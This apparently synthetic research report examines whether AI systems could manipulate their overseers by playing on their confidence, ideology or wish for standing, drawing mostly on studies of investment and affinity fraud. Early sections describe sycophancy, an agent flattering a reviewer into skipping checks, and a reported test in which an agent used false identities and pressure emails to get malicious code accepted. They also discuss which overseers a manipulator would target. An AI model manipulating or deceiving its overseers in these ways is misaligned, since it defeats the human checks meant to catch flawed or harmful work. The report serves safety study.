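# Manipulation of AI Overseers Through Their Self-Image and Expertise

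## Who checks AI systems and what tailored manipulation means

People check AI systems at many points in their development and use. They rate answers during training, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, read the code that AI agents write, and help decide whether a company releases a model. An *overseer* is anyone who tests, grades, monitors or approves an AI system or its work. Many overseers are experts, and the value of oversight depends on their judgement.

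That judgement could fail if an AI system wins approval by playing on its overseers' beliefs that they are good at their jobs, that their values are right, or that colleagues respect them. This can happen without any plan on the system's part. If raters score flattering answers above accurate ones, training on those scores will tend to produce flattery. Almost nobody has directly measured whether experts are more vulnerable to such influence than other people, or which teams of overseers resist it.

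### Who the overseers are

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk. Several people usually share this work across three layers, which the paper illustrates with a hospital example. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches for declining performance over many cases and may retrain the system. A compliance officer can order retraining based on patients' reports. A designer who wrongly trusts the system puts more people at risk than a radiologist who does, because the mistake affects every later patient instead of one.

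Companies that build language models have raters choose the better of several answers, then train the models towards those choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers, hired through data platforms, who do this along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Each choice has little effect, but together they shape how the model answers everyone. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that contracting firms engage lawyers, PhD holders and medical doctors as raters. These experts decide whether a legal or medical answer is right, which a generalist often cannot tell.

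Red-teamers deliberately attack a model. OpenAI had internal and external testers search its GPT-6 Astra model for jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards. The company also tested the model on requests drawn partly from human red-teaming, so the attacks red-teamers think of affect what later tests can find.

An AI developer's own safety researchers run most of the evaluations and interpret the results, often from mixed evidence. Anthropic's staff, for example, raised their rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outside evaluators give a second opinion, which Anthropic uses in its risk ratings and launch decisions, but they depend on the developer for access. eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations.

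Users also check AI systems. AI agents ask for permission as they work, so a programmer who wants code written ends up approving each step and reviewing the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also discuss *automation bias*, which is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Both can happen without a manipulator, but they would make manipulation easier.

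### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Manipulation* is influence that works by misleading people or exploiting a weakness, whereas honest persuasion gives them good reasons. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up to the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny.

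An agent that wants a reviewer to accept its code can persuade, deceive or manipulate her. It persuades her if it shows her all the test results, including the failures, and argues that the failures are harmless. It deceives her if it hides the failures. It manipulates her if it leaves the failures visible but encourages her to feel that someone with her experience doesn't need to look, and it can do this without saying anything false about the code.

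Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. On the trickery view, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unfitting emotion, or too much attention to something irrelevant. Flattery fits this view well, because a compliment may be true and still draw attention away from whether the work is any good. The pressure view covers nagging and peer pressure, which make refusing more unpleasant. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both trickery and pressure, describing manipulation as deception or "playing upon a supposed weakness". Because the weakness need only be "supposed", a manipulator can start from a guess.

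Another philosopher in the entry, Moti Gorin, holds that manipulation can work through a person's reasoning, without bypassing it, and still fail to track the real reasons. If he is right, skill at reasoning does not in itself protect an overseer, and a clever one may build a better argument for the conclusion that somebody steered her towards.

Several of these accounts require an intention to manipulate, and it is unclear whether language models have intentions in the relevant sense. The definition above depends only on how the influence works, so it also covers answers that training has shaped to exploit a rater's vanity. Some cases remain hard to classify, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

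*Tailoring* means fitting a message to what the sender knows or guesses about the recipient. A doctor and a patient should get different explanations of the same scan, and both explanations can be honest. Yet *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of manipulation in conversations with AI, treats manipulation as especially troubling when it is tailored to an individual. Tailoring becomes manipulative when it helps the AI's work avoid scrutiny instead of helping the person judge it.

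### What a message can be fitted to

*Self-image* is what people believe, and want to keep believing, about their own competence, values and standing. A manipulator can exploit their desire to keep these beliefs.

An overseer's confidence in her own skill is the most obvious target for manipulation. A reviewer who is sure she would notice a serious error may conclude that there is none when she doesn't see one. Influence that bolsters her confidence therefore makes further checking seem unnecessary to her.

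Ideology includes political and moral convictions as well as professional ones, such as the belief that a certain safety method is a dead end or that current models cannot do a certain thing. People tend to question a conclusion less when they already favour it. The nearest human parallel is *affinity fraud*, which spreads through a group whose members trust one another because they share an identity.

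The wish for standing is a wish to be well regarded by others. An overseer may enjoy a system's praise, or may approve a doubtful result because objecting would make her look slow or ignorant in front of colleagues. Someone who doubts her own ability can be more susceptible to this than someone who is sure of it, so vanity and confidence are different traits. No single remedy will work for every weakness. For example, scoring reviewers against known answers might correct misplaced confidence without changing their ideology.

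Language models already show a general form of this behaviour in *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user rather than answer accurately. For teams, the worry is a *shared weakness*, a belief or trait common to several members that lets one approach mislead them all. Suppose each of two reviewers lets a bad change through 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same change 1% of the time. If they fail on the same cases because they hold the same belief, both will miss it 10% of the time, the same rate as one reviewer alone.

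### Expertise and confidence

*Expertise* is knowledge or skill as measured by performance. Confidence is how good people think their own judgement is, and *overconfidence* is confidence that exceeds the measured accuracy of that judgement.

A reviewer who finds eight of ten planted errors but believes she found all ten is skilled and overconfident. A colleague who finds four and believes he found four is less skilled but judges himself accurately. A questionnaire that asked both how good they are would rank her higher partly because she is overconfident, and it could not show whether her skill or her overconfidence made her easier or harder to manipulate. Job titles and years of service are similarly flawed measures of expertise. Any claim that "experts" fall for something therefore depends on whether the researchers tested what people could do or asked them how much they knew.

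### Targeting and susceptibility

*Exposure*, the overall chance that a manipulator succeeds with someone, combines two quantities. *Targeting* is how often a manipulator approaches that person. *Susceptibility* is the chance that the person yields once approached. In the simplest case, with at most one approach:

exposure = targeting × susceptibility

Suppose a manipulator approaches an expert with probability 0.6 and a novice with probability 0.1. When approached, the expert yields 10% of the time and the novice 30%. The manipulator then succeeds with the expert in 0.6 × 0.10 = 6% of cases and with the novice in 0.1 × 0.30 = 3%, so he fools the expert twice as often even though she is a third as likely to yield when approached. In general, he fools the expert more often whenever the ratio of targeting (expert to novice, here six to one) exceeds the ratio of susceptibility (novice to expert,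 here three to one). With these numbers, he would fool both equally often if he approached the expert with probability 0.3.

An overseer who reads an AI system's work every day may face many attempts at manipulation, which raises the chance that she yields at least once. If she has a 10% chance of yielding to each of ten independent attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a clumsy one may make her suspicious of later ones, and a long run of good work may make her less careful.

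An incident in July 2026 shows that an AI agent may target people for their authority, whether or not they are easy to manipulate. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent submitted the code under one false identity and endorsed it under another. It also sent emails pressing the project's maintainer to approve the code, because the maintainer had the power to accept it. The attempt failed. According to eWeek, a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards, so the case does not show how often such attempts happen in ordinary use. A single refusal also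 provides very little evidence about how susceptible people are to this kind of manipulation.

### Two rival expectations about experts

On one view, experts should be the hardest people to fool. Manipulating an overseer works only if she reaches a wrong verdict on some piece of work, and flattery doesn't stop an expert from seeing for herself that a proof fails or a dose is too high. According to Gaube and colleagues, detecting errors depends partly on the overseer's ability to identify them, and Mitchell and colleagues treat solid domain knowledge as a prerequisite for stepping in when automation fails. On this view, an expert's confidence is mostly earned, since someone who is right more often than others should trust herself more.

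The opposing view is that experts trust themselves too much and are worth more effort to deceive. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which expert users relied too heavily on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Experienced developers also took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Nobody was trying to manipulate these people, so the findings show only a weakness that a manipulator might exploit. Experts can also approve a model's release or a code change, which novices usually cannot, so a manipulator has reason to concentrate on experts even if they are harder to fool.

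Distinguishing how often people are targeted from how susceptible they are resolves much of the dispute. Experts can be less susceptible but targeted more often, as in the invented example. Part of what remains unsettled is how much expertise lowers susceptibility and whether the extra targeting outweighs that. Simply multiplying targeting by susceptibility also ignores that a manipulator who puts more effort into one person can tailor the approach better, so heavy targeting may itself raise the 10%.

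### Why the evidence is indirect

A direct test would give working overseers an AI system that tries to manipulate them through their self-image, vary the tailoring, and compare their bad approvals with those of non-experts. Ethics is one obstacle to such a test. Akbulut and colleagues kept the possible harm low in their nine studies of public policy, finance and health, which involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, because they could not defend causing participants real harm. They recruited through crowd-working platforms, so their results apply to the public much more than to safety researchers. They also found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so counting a model's attempts is a poor substitute for measuring how people respond.

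Developers can test AI systems for manipulation using simulated people, but the results are hard to interpret. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in a range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

Levy and colleagues also point out that staff at leading AI companies are difficult to recruit for experiments, and that observing gradual persuasion would require long studies. They add that neither AI safety researchers nor social scientists have given the subject much attention. AI safety researchers have concentrated on technical sabotage and often assumed that the human check is reliable, while social scientists have studied persuasion mainly in connection with elections and similar public concerns. In a survey that Levy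 and colleagues published in September 2026, eight researchers disagreed widely about how effective AI persuasion of overseers would be.

The available evidence comes from related subjects, and each kind has a different limitation. Surveys of fraud victims and records of affinity fraud reflect who was exposed to fraud, but often omit people who were approached and not deceived. Case histories of deceived experts prove that such deception happens, but they can't show how often it succeeds because they are selected from successful cases. Studies of professionals examine people more like overseers, though many involve no AI. Tests of language models show what a system does to please its judge, but not whether a real judge would be swayed. Experiments with people and groups can approach everyone equally, which helps measure susceptibility but not whom a manipulator would target.

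## Surveys of fraud victims: knowledge, confidence and losses

Someone selling a fraudulent investment, much like a manipulator of overseers, tries to get a person with some knowledge to approve something that wouldn't survive careful scrutiny. Researchers have surveyed fraud victims for decades, but the evidence is weaker than they often suggest for the surprising claim that victims of investment fraud know more about finance than other people do. A good part of the evidence that does exist reflects how often fraudsters approach knowledgeable people. If the claim were true, it would be a good reason to worry about expert overseers.

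### A confident public and an impossible offer

Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, surveyed 1,004 US adults for the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that regulates American brokerage firms. On a five-point scale, 71% chose one of the top two points for their confidence that they could spot a fraud before it cost them money. Yet 63% said they would invest in an opportunity promising a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% every year for five years (21% definitely and 42% probably), although no honest seller can promise that.

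Since 71% of the sample were confident and 63% would take the offer, at least 34% must have been both confident and willing to take it. Among people who already owned investments, 75% were confident and 72% would invest, so at least 47% were both. Only 52% of non-investors would take the offer. Among people earning over $100,000, 74% would take it, compared with 58% of those earning under $50,000.

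People with higher incomes and more education reported fraud losses less often, although the figures above make experienced people look easier to fool. In the same survey, 14% of people thought they had definitely or probably lost money to fraud in the past year. The rate was 19% among those earning under $50,000 and 10% among those earning $100,000 or more, even though high earners did worse on the test. By education, it was 22% among people who had not finished high school and 11% among college graduates.

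The wording of the question may explain some of this. A person who never invests may turn down the offer for that reason alone, and the researchers would count her refusal as detecting the fraud. An investor may take the question literally and say she would like a guaranteed 25%. Respondents risked no money and had no seller to look up. The losses also covered every kind of fraud, not just investment fraud, so a group could be bad at judging investments and still lose less overall.

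Poorer and less educated people may have lost more because fraudsters approached them more often or because they were more susceptible. They reported fewer suspicious messages than others did, which would suggest higher susceptibility. But respondents were asked only about messages they had suspected of being fraudulent, and people who don't recognise a scam don't report receiving one. The number of reported messages therefore partly reflects how well people detect scams, as well as how often they are targeted.

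Of the people who had lost money to fraud in the past year, 42% were confident of spotting it, against 76% of the rest. These figures imply that about 8% of confident people had lost money, compared with about 28% of the others. However, respondents rated their confidence after any losses, and losing money to fraud gives people good reason to feel less confident, so the figures don't establish that confidence protects people. If victims had started out as confident as everyone else, the whole gap would appear if a little under half of the confident victims lost their confidence because of the fraud.

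Fontes and colleagues suggest that reverse causation may also explain another result. People who kept up with news about fraud lost money no less often than people who didn't (15% against 12%), perhaps because many start reading about fraud after it has happened to them. This problem affects much of the field because, according to a TIAA Institute research paper (2018), past studies of risk factors for fraud used retrospective data or data from a single point in time.

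### Where the knowledgeable victim comes from

The claim comes largely from the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006). The Consumer Fraud Research Group, which conducted the study, telephoned 165 people who had verifiably lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud, and 150 randomly selected non-victims over the age of 45. The investment victims, about 71 people judging by the percentages, answered 57.75% of eight questions about finance correctly, against 41% for the non-victims. The researchers had expected the investment victims to know less than the non-victims. Lottery victims scored lowest, at 31.53%.

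The researchers write that investment victims scored almost 27 percentage points higher than non-victims, but their table gives just under 17. The groups were also poorly matched, since some 69% of the investment victims had a college degree, against 37% of the non-victims, and the victims had higher incomes. Fraudsters selling investments look for people with money, so their victims will tend to know more about finance than a random sample of the public even if knowledge has no effect on who falls for the fraud.

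To deal with this, the team picked out 73 "likely active investors" among the non-victims. They scored 48.29%, which cut the victims' lead to about nine points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059). The category was also loose, because people qualified if they met two of five conditions. Someone with a degree and a retirement plan counted as an active investor even if they owned no shares.

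Victims did slightly worse than the likely investors on compound interest and on whether diversification lowers risk, which only 34% of victims answered correctly. They did much better on details of financial products, such as whether mutual funds pay a guaranteed return (73% against 55%). They might have learned such details from long conversations with a salesman or from the aftermath of a loss. The team tested people after the fraud, so it could not tell whether the knowledge or the fraud came first.

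The researchers offered three possible explanations. One was that people fail to use what they know when it matters. Another, which they called the "Expert Snare", was that the fraudster praises the victim's expertise, and the victim then avoids probing questions for fear of looking ignorant. They favoured the third, that knowing how bonds work helps people deal with honest brokers but gives no protection against persuasion tactics.

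Their evidence for the Expert Snare was weak. In another part of the project, they coded 1,103 uses of persuasion tactics in 128 transcripts of fraudulent sales calls. Praise for expertise was not among the thirteen common tactics they listed, which were led by the promise of riches (248 uses) and false scarcity (168). The callers did tailor their pitches by questioning people at length about their lives and using the answers later. One fraudster described praying for fifteen minutes at the start of each call with a religious victim. But the callers were talking to investigators they believed were elderly consumers, so the recordings are a poor place to look for the flattery of experts. The survey gives the idea slightly more support, because a larger share of investment victims than of likely active investors reported relying on their own experience and knowledge. That could reflect pride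 or the habits of people who manage their own money.

This study is strong because the team had confirmed the losses. When asked about fraud, only 20% to 60% of these confirmed victims admitted to having been defrauded, depending on how the question was worded. The FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* (2013) similarly found that 11% of respondents had lost money in a likely fraud, but only 4% acknowledged being victims when asked directly. Surveys that rely on self-report therefore miss many victims, and they could easily miss a larger share of experts than of novices. If fraudsters deceived 10% of each group, and 20% of the deceived experts admitted it compared with 60% of the deceived novices, a survey would find that 2% of experts and 6% of novices had been defrauded. Experts would seem three times safer only because more of them were too embarrassed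 to admit they had been deceived.

British research gives only limited support to the American result. *The psychology of scams* (2009), written by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, lists among its key findings that victims often have better than average knowledge of the scam's subject. It attributes this to overconfidence, saying that people who know an area trust their first impression and look for information that supports it. The finding came from interviews with 25 people who had lost money. One had dealt with London stockbrokers and assumed that the fraudulent firm was like any other. Another had worked for years in the industry the bogus investment was in. These accounts make the explanation believable, but the interviewers did not test knowledge and had no comparison group of people who had refused, so they could not show that the victims knew more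 than average.

The Exeter team compared victims with non-victims by questionnaire, in two samples of 103 and 116 usable replies. The questions covered topics such as trust in authority, sunk costs and trouble with mathematics, but no scale measured background knowledge. Victims reported putting more mental effort into the scam than non-victims did, which is relevant to experts. The researchers explain that non-victims throw most scams away at a glance, while a victim gets drawn into studying the details. Studying a misleading document carefully may be worse than quickly refusing to engage with it, but an overseer can't throw away the work she has to review.

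General research on overconfidence had led the Exeter researchers to expect knowledgeable people to be more vulnerable. They cited American work by Doug Shadel and Karla Schweitzer-Pak as confirmation, but Shadel also belonged to the 2006 team, so this support was less independent of the original claim than it looks. In *Survey Identifies Common Traits in Victims of Investment Fraud* (2017), an article from AARP, the American organisation for older people, Shadel described the victims in previous surveys as usually older, financially literate men with more education and higher incomes.

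*Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and colleagues, 2020) compared 214 known victims with 813 other investors, a better comparison group than the general public used in Shadel's previous survey. Victims were older, more often male and more materialistic. They traded more often and bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and free-lunch seminars. The paper's abstract lists no difference in financial knowledge.

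Many of these differences concern contact with sellers. According to AARP, which ran the survey, 58% of victims received at least one investment sales call a month, against 32% of other investors. 42% of victims made five or more investment decisions a year, against 11% of other investors. People who make decisions more often give fraudsters more chances. The losses may also have led to some of the calls, since fraudsters put past victims on what the Exeter report calls a "suckers list".

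### Separating approaches from yielding

If fraudsters approach knowledgeable people more often, those people could be victims more often even if their knowledge makes them less likely to yield to any one approach. Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola tried to separate these effects in a chapter of Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus's *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World* (2017). They used an online survey of 1,721 Americans aged 40 to 94, of whom 10% counted as victims of investment fraud. A five-question quiz measured financial literacy. To measure targeting, respondents were given descriptions of nine kinds of offer that are often fraudulent, such as oil and gas schemes, and reported which ones they had ever received.

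Kieffer and Mottola then estimated how each characteristic related to the odds of being a victim, holding the other characteristics constant. They ran the model three times, adding variables each time. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 1.40 means the odds are 1.40 times as high, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

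| Characteristic | Demographics only | With literacy and attitudes added | With targeting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | 1.31* | 1.40* | 1.16 |
| Household income of $50,000 or more | 1.58* | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Male | 1.72* | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| College degree | 1.42* | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| One more correct answer on literacy quiz | not included | 1.40* | 1.19* |
| One more type of fraud offered | not included | not included | 1.85* |

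*Odds ratios for being a victim of investment fraud. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.*

College graduates had 42% higher odds of being victims when the model included only demographics. When it also included literacy, attitudes and targeting, a degree made no difference. This is consistent with a separate model of who gets approached, in which graduates reported 33% more kinds of fraudulent offer than non-graduates, and men reported 36% more than women.

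The association with financial literacy weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for targeting. Each extra correct answer multiplied the odds by 1.40 before the adjustment and by 1.19 after it, which halves the association on the model's logarithmic scale. For someone starting at a 10% risk, one more correct answer corresponds to a risk of about 13.5% in the earlier model and 11.7% in the later one.

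The remaining 1.19 seems unlikely to be the effect of knowledge on susceptibility. The model included willingness to take risks but not how much people invested or how often. People who understand finance tend to invest more, so they have more to lose and more chances to lose it. They may also have learned about finance from the fraud, or be better at recognising that a description matches something that happened to them. The survey also counted anyone who had lost a significant sum in one of the nine kinds of offer as a victim, without confirming that the seller was dishonest, so some may have lost money on legitimate investments.

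Targeting had by far the strongest association. In their text Kieffer and Mottola give the ratio as 1.84 for each additional solicitation, but the variable counts different *types* of fraud offered, from none to nine. Ten calls about the same kind of oil scheme count once. If the association were causal, three more types would multiply the odds by 1.84³, or about 6.2. For someone starting at a 10% risk:

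starting odds = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11

new odds = 0.11 × 6.2 ≈ 0.69

new risk = 0.69 / 1.69 ≈ 41%

Most of this association could come from people having more chances to be fooled, without repeated approaches making anyone easier to fool. Suppose everyone has the same 7% chance of losing money on each type of fraud offered, however many others they have received. Given how many types the respondents reported, about 10% of them would then be victims, as in the survey. The risk would be 7% for someone offered one type and about 25% for someone offered four, an odds ratio of roughly 1.65 per type.

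The survey's design inflates the figure further. Only respondents who reported receiving an offer were asked about losses, so everyone else counted as a non-victim. As Kieffer and Mottola acknowledge, this missed victims who had sought out the fraudster. Losing money can also lead to later approaches, as well as result from earlier ones, because victims can end up on the "suckers list".

### Knowing a subject and knowing its frauds

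Other studies find that knowledge protects people, but this depends heavily on what the knowledge is about. In *Does One Size Fit All?*, DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,375 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. All had been targets, which removes much of the problem with the earlier surveys. Of these, 719 had responded to the scammer, and 307 of those had lost money.

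Having already heard of a particular scam reduced people's vulnerability to it by up to an estimated 86%. General financial literacy also helped, but less consistently. People with higher financial literacy were less likely to lose money to scams that promised a reward, such as fake investments and lotteries. The brief is inconsistent about scams built on threats, such as bogus tax demands. One passage and the summary table list financial literacy as protective, but another passage says it is not.

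In scams that promised a reward, people who did well on tests of financial literacy were less likely to lose money. People with higher incomes or some college education were more likely to, even though income and education are often used as stand-ins for expertise. In threat-based scams, people who rated themselves highly at handling everyday finances were more likely to lose money. This is about the clearest sign in these surveys that people's knowledge and their opinion of themselves can have opposite effects.

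The sample is biased because people can report a scam only once they have recognised it, so it leaves out those who still believed the scammer. People who hung up and then filed a report are also probably more alert than most. The 86% is the largest estimate rather than a typical one, and people may misremember what they knew beforehand. Even so, other research points in the same direction. ThinkAdvisor's *Why Some Consumers Are More Vulnerable to Financial Scams* (2021) describes an analysis of 1,408 people who had reported scams, probably drawn from the same survey, that linked losing money to low financial literacy. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* (2025) cites several studies in which knowledge of scams and fraudsters' tactics helped protect consumers. Trials of warnings and training, covered later in this report, can test cause and effect.

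Christian Engels, Kamlesh Kumar and Dennis Philip studied fraud detection among about 5,500 US residents. *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (Rand, McCrae and Martin, 2025) reports that people in their study with more financial knowledge were better at detecting fraud, while prudent habits such as budgeting and paying bills on time were not enough. This finding need not contradict the 2006 study, though the two are often contrasted, because Engels and his co-authors defined fraud as unauthorised access to someone's accounts. People can notice a strange charge on a bank statement by checking their records, without anyone trying to persuade them that the charge is legitimate. Financial knowledge could help much more with that than with resisting a persuasive salesman.

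A similar difference probably exists in AI oversight. A programmer may know a language thoroughly but never have seen an agent write code that passes the tests without doing the job. Her general skill helps her find ordinary bugs, but the fraud surveys give some reason to think that knowing that trick would protect her more.

### Does overconfidence make the difference?

Overconfidence would reconcile the conflicting results. Financial knowledge might help people judge an offer but also make them overconfident, and the second effect might sometimes outweigh the first. Kieffer and Mottola suggest this as a possible reason why financially literate people appear so often among the victims. They cite a 2014 study of older Americans by Keith Gamble and colleagues, which found that overconfidence was a risk factor for fraud. The idea is a reasonable guess, but that study did not establish that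 overconfidence explains the link between literacy and fraud, and Kieffer and Mottola's own model did not include a measure of overconfidence.

Rand and colleagues used a 2018 survey of American investors to sort 1,989 people by their scores on a ten-question test of investment knowledge and by how much they thought they knew. The 490 "overconfident" investors had low scores but above-average confidence. They trusted market regulation more than others did, felt more comfortable making investment decisions, and were willing to take larger risks for larger returns. Victims of investment fraud tend to share these traits.

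However, the researchers did not ask whether any of these investors had been defrauded, and some of the traits they shared with victims are sensible. High-knowledge investors resembled victims in trading most often and holding the most in shares, but shares have historically earned more than safer investments. Rand and colleagues also grouped all 1,093 high scorers together regardless of confidence, so the study cannot show whether knowledgeable people who overrate themselves are worse off than equally knowledgeable people who don't.

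Two results contradicted the study's predictions. Overconfident investors worried more about fraud than other investors did, and they were the most likely to run background checks on financial professionals. This conflicts with the usual account of overconfidence, in which people who feel sure of themselves stop checking. The pattern is weak, since the model explained only about 4–5% of the variation in background checks, and the survey took place during a fall in the stock market that may have made everyone nervous. Still, it suggests that a manipulator could not count on an overconfident reviewer to skip the checks.

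## Records of affinity fraud and of checkers who share ties with the checked

People often accept the word of someone like themselves, and affinity fraud relies on that habit. Even an investor who runs a background check has to decide whose word to accept. Most of the records concern Ponzi schemes, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls it profit. The records provide fair evidence that these schemes last longer among people who share a bond, but weaker evidence about why.

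### How membership takes the place of a check

The fraud often begins with one respected member of a group. He invests, asks for some money back after a few months and gets it. This is a weak test, because a Ponzi scheme can also repay him while new money keeps coming in. His friends assume he has checked the investment carefully, so they check it less carefully themselves. The next person then sees several endorsements, all of which may rest on the first man's withdrawal. Once most of the group has joined, anyone who asks to see the accounts is also questioning friends' judgement and starts to seem disloyal.

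Researchers can trace the spread of WinCapita, a Finnish scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008, unusually closely because people could join only if an existing member invited them. Rantala (2016), in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, used police interviews with over 3,000 of its more than 10,000 investors to work out who had invited whom. Most people joined after their inviter had made a profit. Investors put in about €104 million and took out €89 million, so members could point to plenty of successful withdrawals.

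In September 2007 a television journalist suggested that WinCapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors told the police that the broadcast had strengthened their faith in it. The authorities took no visible action afterwards, so investors concluded that officials must have examined WinCapita and approved of it. But the Finnish financial regulator had decided that autumn, on the information it had, that WinCapita fell outside its supervision. About 26% of the investors joined in 2008, before the scheme collapsed at the start of March.

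There is little evidence for the last step, where doubt comes to seem disloyal. Several investors refused to accept that the club was a fraud whatever the police showed them, but the pain of losing money could explain this as easily as loyalty to friends.

People invested more when their inviter had higher standing than they did. The median inviter earned €9,450 a year more than the person invited. *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (Rantala, 2017) compared investors who had the same inviter, to rule out the inviter's general persuasiveness as an explanation. Those who earned less than their inviter put in more money, by an amount equal to 6–12% of their annual income. That is a large difference, since the median investor put in 23% of a year's income. People also invested more if the inviter was older or better educated than they were. The version published in 2019 kept these findings.

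Investors may have thought a richer friend was a better judge, or they may have wanted to keep up with him. The second explanation fits somewhat better, because the income gap had its largest effect where the inviter earned only slightly more than the investor, and the inviter's absolute income had no clear effect. Some of the pattern may also be an artefact. Rantala divided each investment by the investor's income, so an income recorded too low would make both the investment and the inviter's relative income look larger.

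Most inviters seem to have been sincere. WinCapita credited them with 20% of the profits of anyone they brought in, but they also invested more of their own money than other members did, by about 13–14% of a year's income. A member who looked for bad faith in the friend who recommended the club would usually have found none.

A few people did most of the recruiting. A quarter of investors invited anyone, and the typical inviter brought in two people, but one brought in 120. Rantala simulated a network with the same number of inviters and the same average number of recruits, but with the recruits spread at random. The scheme took 161 steps on average to reach everyone in the simulated network, compared with 15 in the real one. If verdicts on AI systems spread among researchers in a similar way, a manipulator would gain most by convincing the few people whose opinions others repeat.

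The police did not record who turned down an invitation, so the data cannot show how susceptible anyone was. About 38% of the investors had a degree, compared with 28% of Finnish adults, but graduates may have had more friends in the club. Chinese police data have the same problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that women were more likely to enter a Ponzi scheme through other women, and older investors through older people. They interpret this as people being more susceptible to others like themselves. Targeting could equally explain it, since women may have more female friends who could invite them.

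### Ties in prosecuted schemes

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) draws on court filings from 376 schemes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme had 150 investors and lasted about three years. The most common tie between fraudster and victims was family or friendship (10.6% of schemes), followed by religion (10.4%) and ethnicity (7.2%). Only 1% involved clients of the fraudster's legitimate business.

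Even if no scheme had more than one of these ties, only 29% of the schemes would have one. Deason and colleagues report that 46% of schemes had either an affinity link or elderly victims. That figure is exactly the sum of the separate percentages, including 17% for elderly victims, and it seems to count some schemes twice, because almost 10% had two or more of these features. Without the double counting, the share would be about 36% at most. However, the SEC's lawyers had no duty to mention a tie, and when they mentioned none, the researchers had to record the scheme as having none.

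Schemes with more kinds of affinity tie lasted significantly longer. Those that advertised through mass media lasted about 40% less time than others, perhaps because strangers are harder to reassure or because the advertising also reaches regulators. The paper's abstract suggests that affinity also increased the amount of money raised, but the regressions do not support this. Paying recruiters was the only factor with a significant effect on the amount raised, and schemes that did so raised about 60% more.

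A scheme that survives for years has longer to spread to the fraudster's cousins and fellow worshippers, and the SEC may describe the victims of a long fraud more fully. Longer-lasting affinity schemes would therefore not by themselves show that members of a close group check less or complain later. Comparisons between states are also inconclusive. Utah, where many residents are Mormons, had 5.6 schemes per million people, second only to Washington DC. But across all the states, Deason and colleagues' main model links a larger number of religious adherents to fewer schemes, after accounting for population.

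These records also depend on who is looking for fraud. In the same model, states with an SEC office had about 4.6 times as many prosecuted schemes as otherwise similar states without one. Part of the difference must come from the SEC putting its offices where there is more money, but it probably also finds more fraud close to its own staff. Nobody knows whether affinity frauds are easier or harder to find than others. A congregation might keep a fraud hidden by settling the matter privately, or news of it might spread quickly among members and make it easier to detect.

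Some fraudsters fake audits. The American Accounting Association's *The Role of Accounting in Ponzi Schemes* summarises later research in which regulators were about 40% less likely to detect schemes that had false audit reports. Schemes with false financial statements took about 30% more from each investor. But in the 2015 sample, the SEC alleged falsely audited accounts in only 13% of cases, so most fraudsters operated without them.

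### Who invested with Madoff and who declined

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in December 2008, when its clients supposedly held $64.8 billion. Many of his victims were Jewish people and charities. In a 2010 working paper, the economists Emily Owens and Michael Shores tested whether American counties where Jewish congregations and charities were more prominent had more Madoff victims. The Madoff Case's *A Map of Trust*, an unsigned online summary, reports that those counties did, even after the economists adjusted for income and distance from New York, and that the link was weaker for non-profit organisations than for individuals. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it adds little to what the victim list already suggests.

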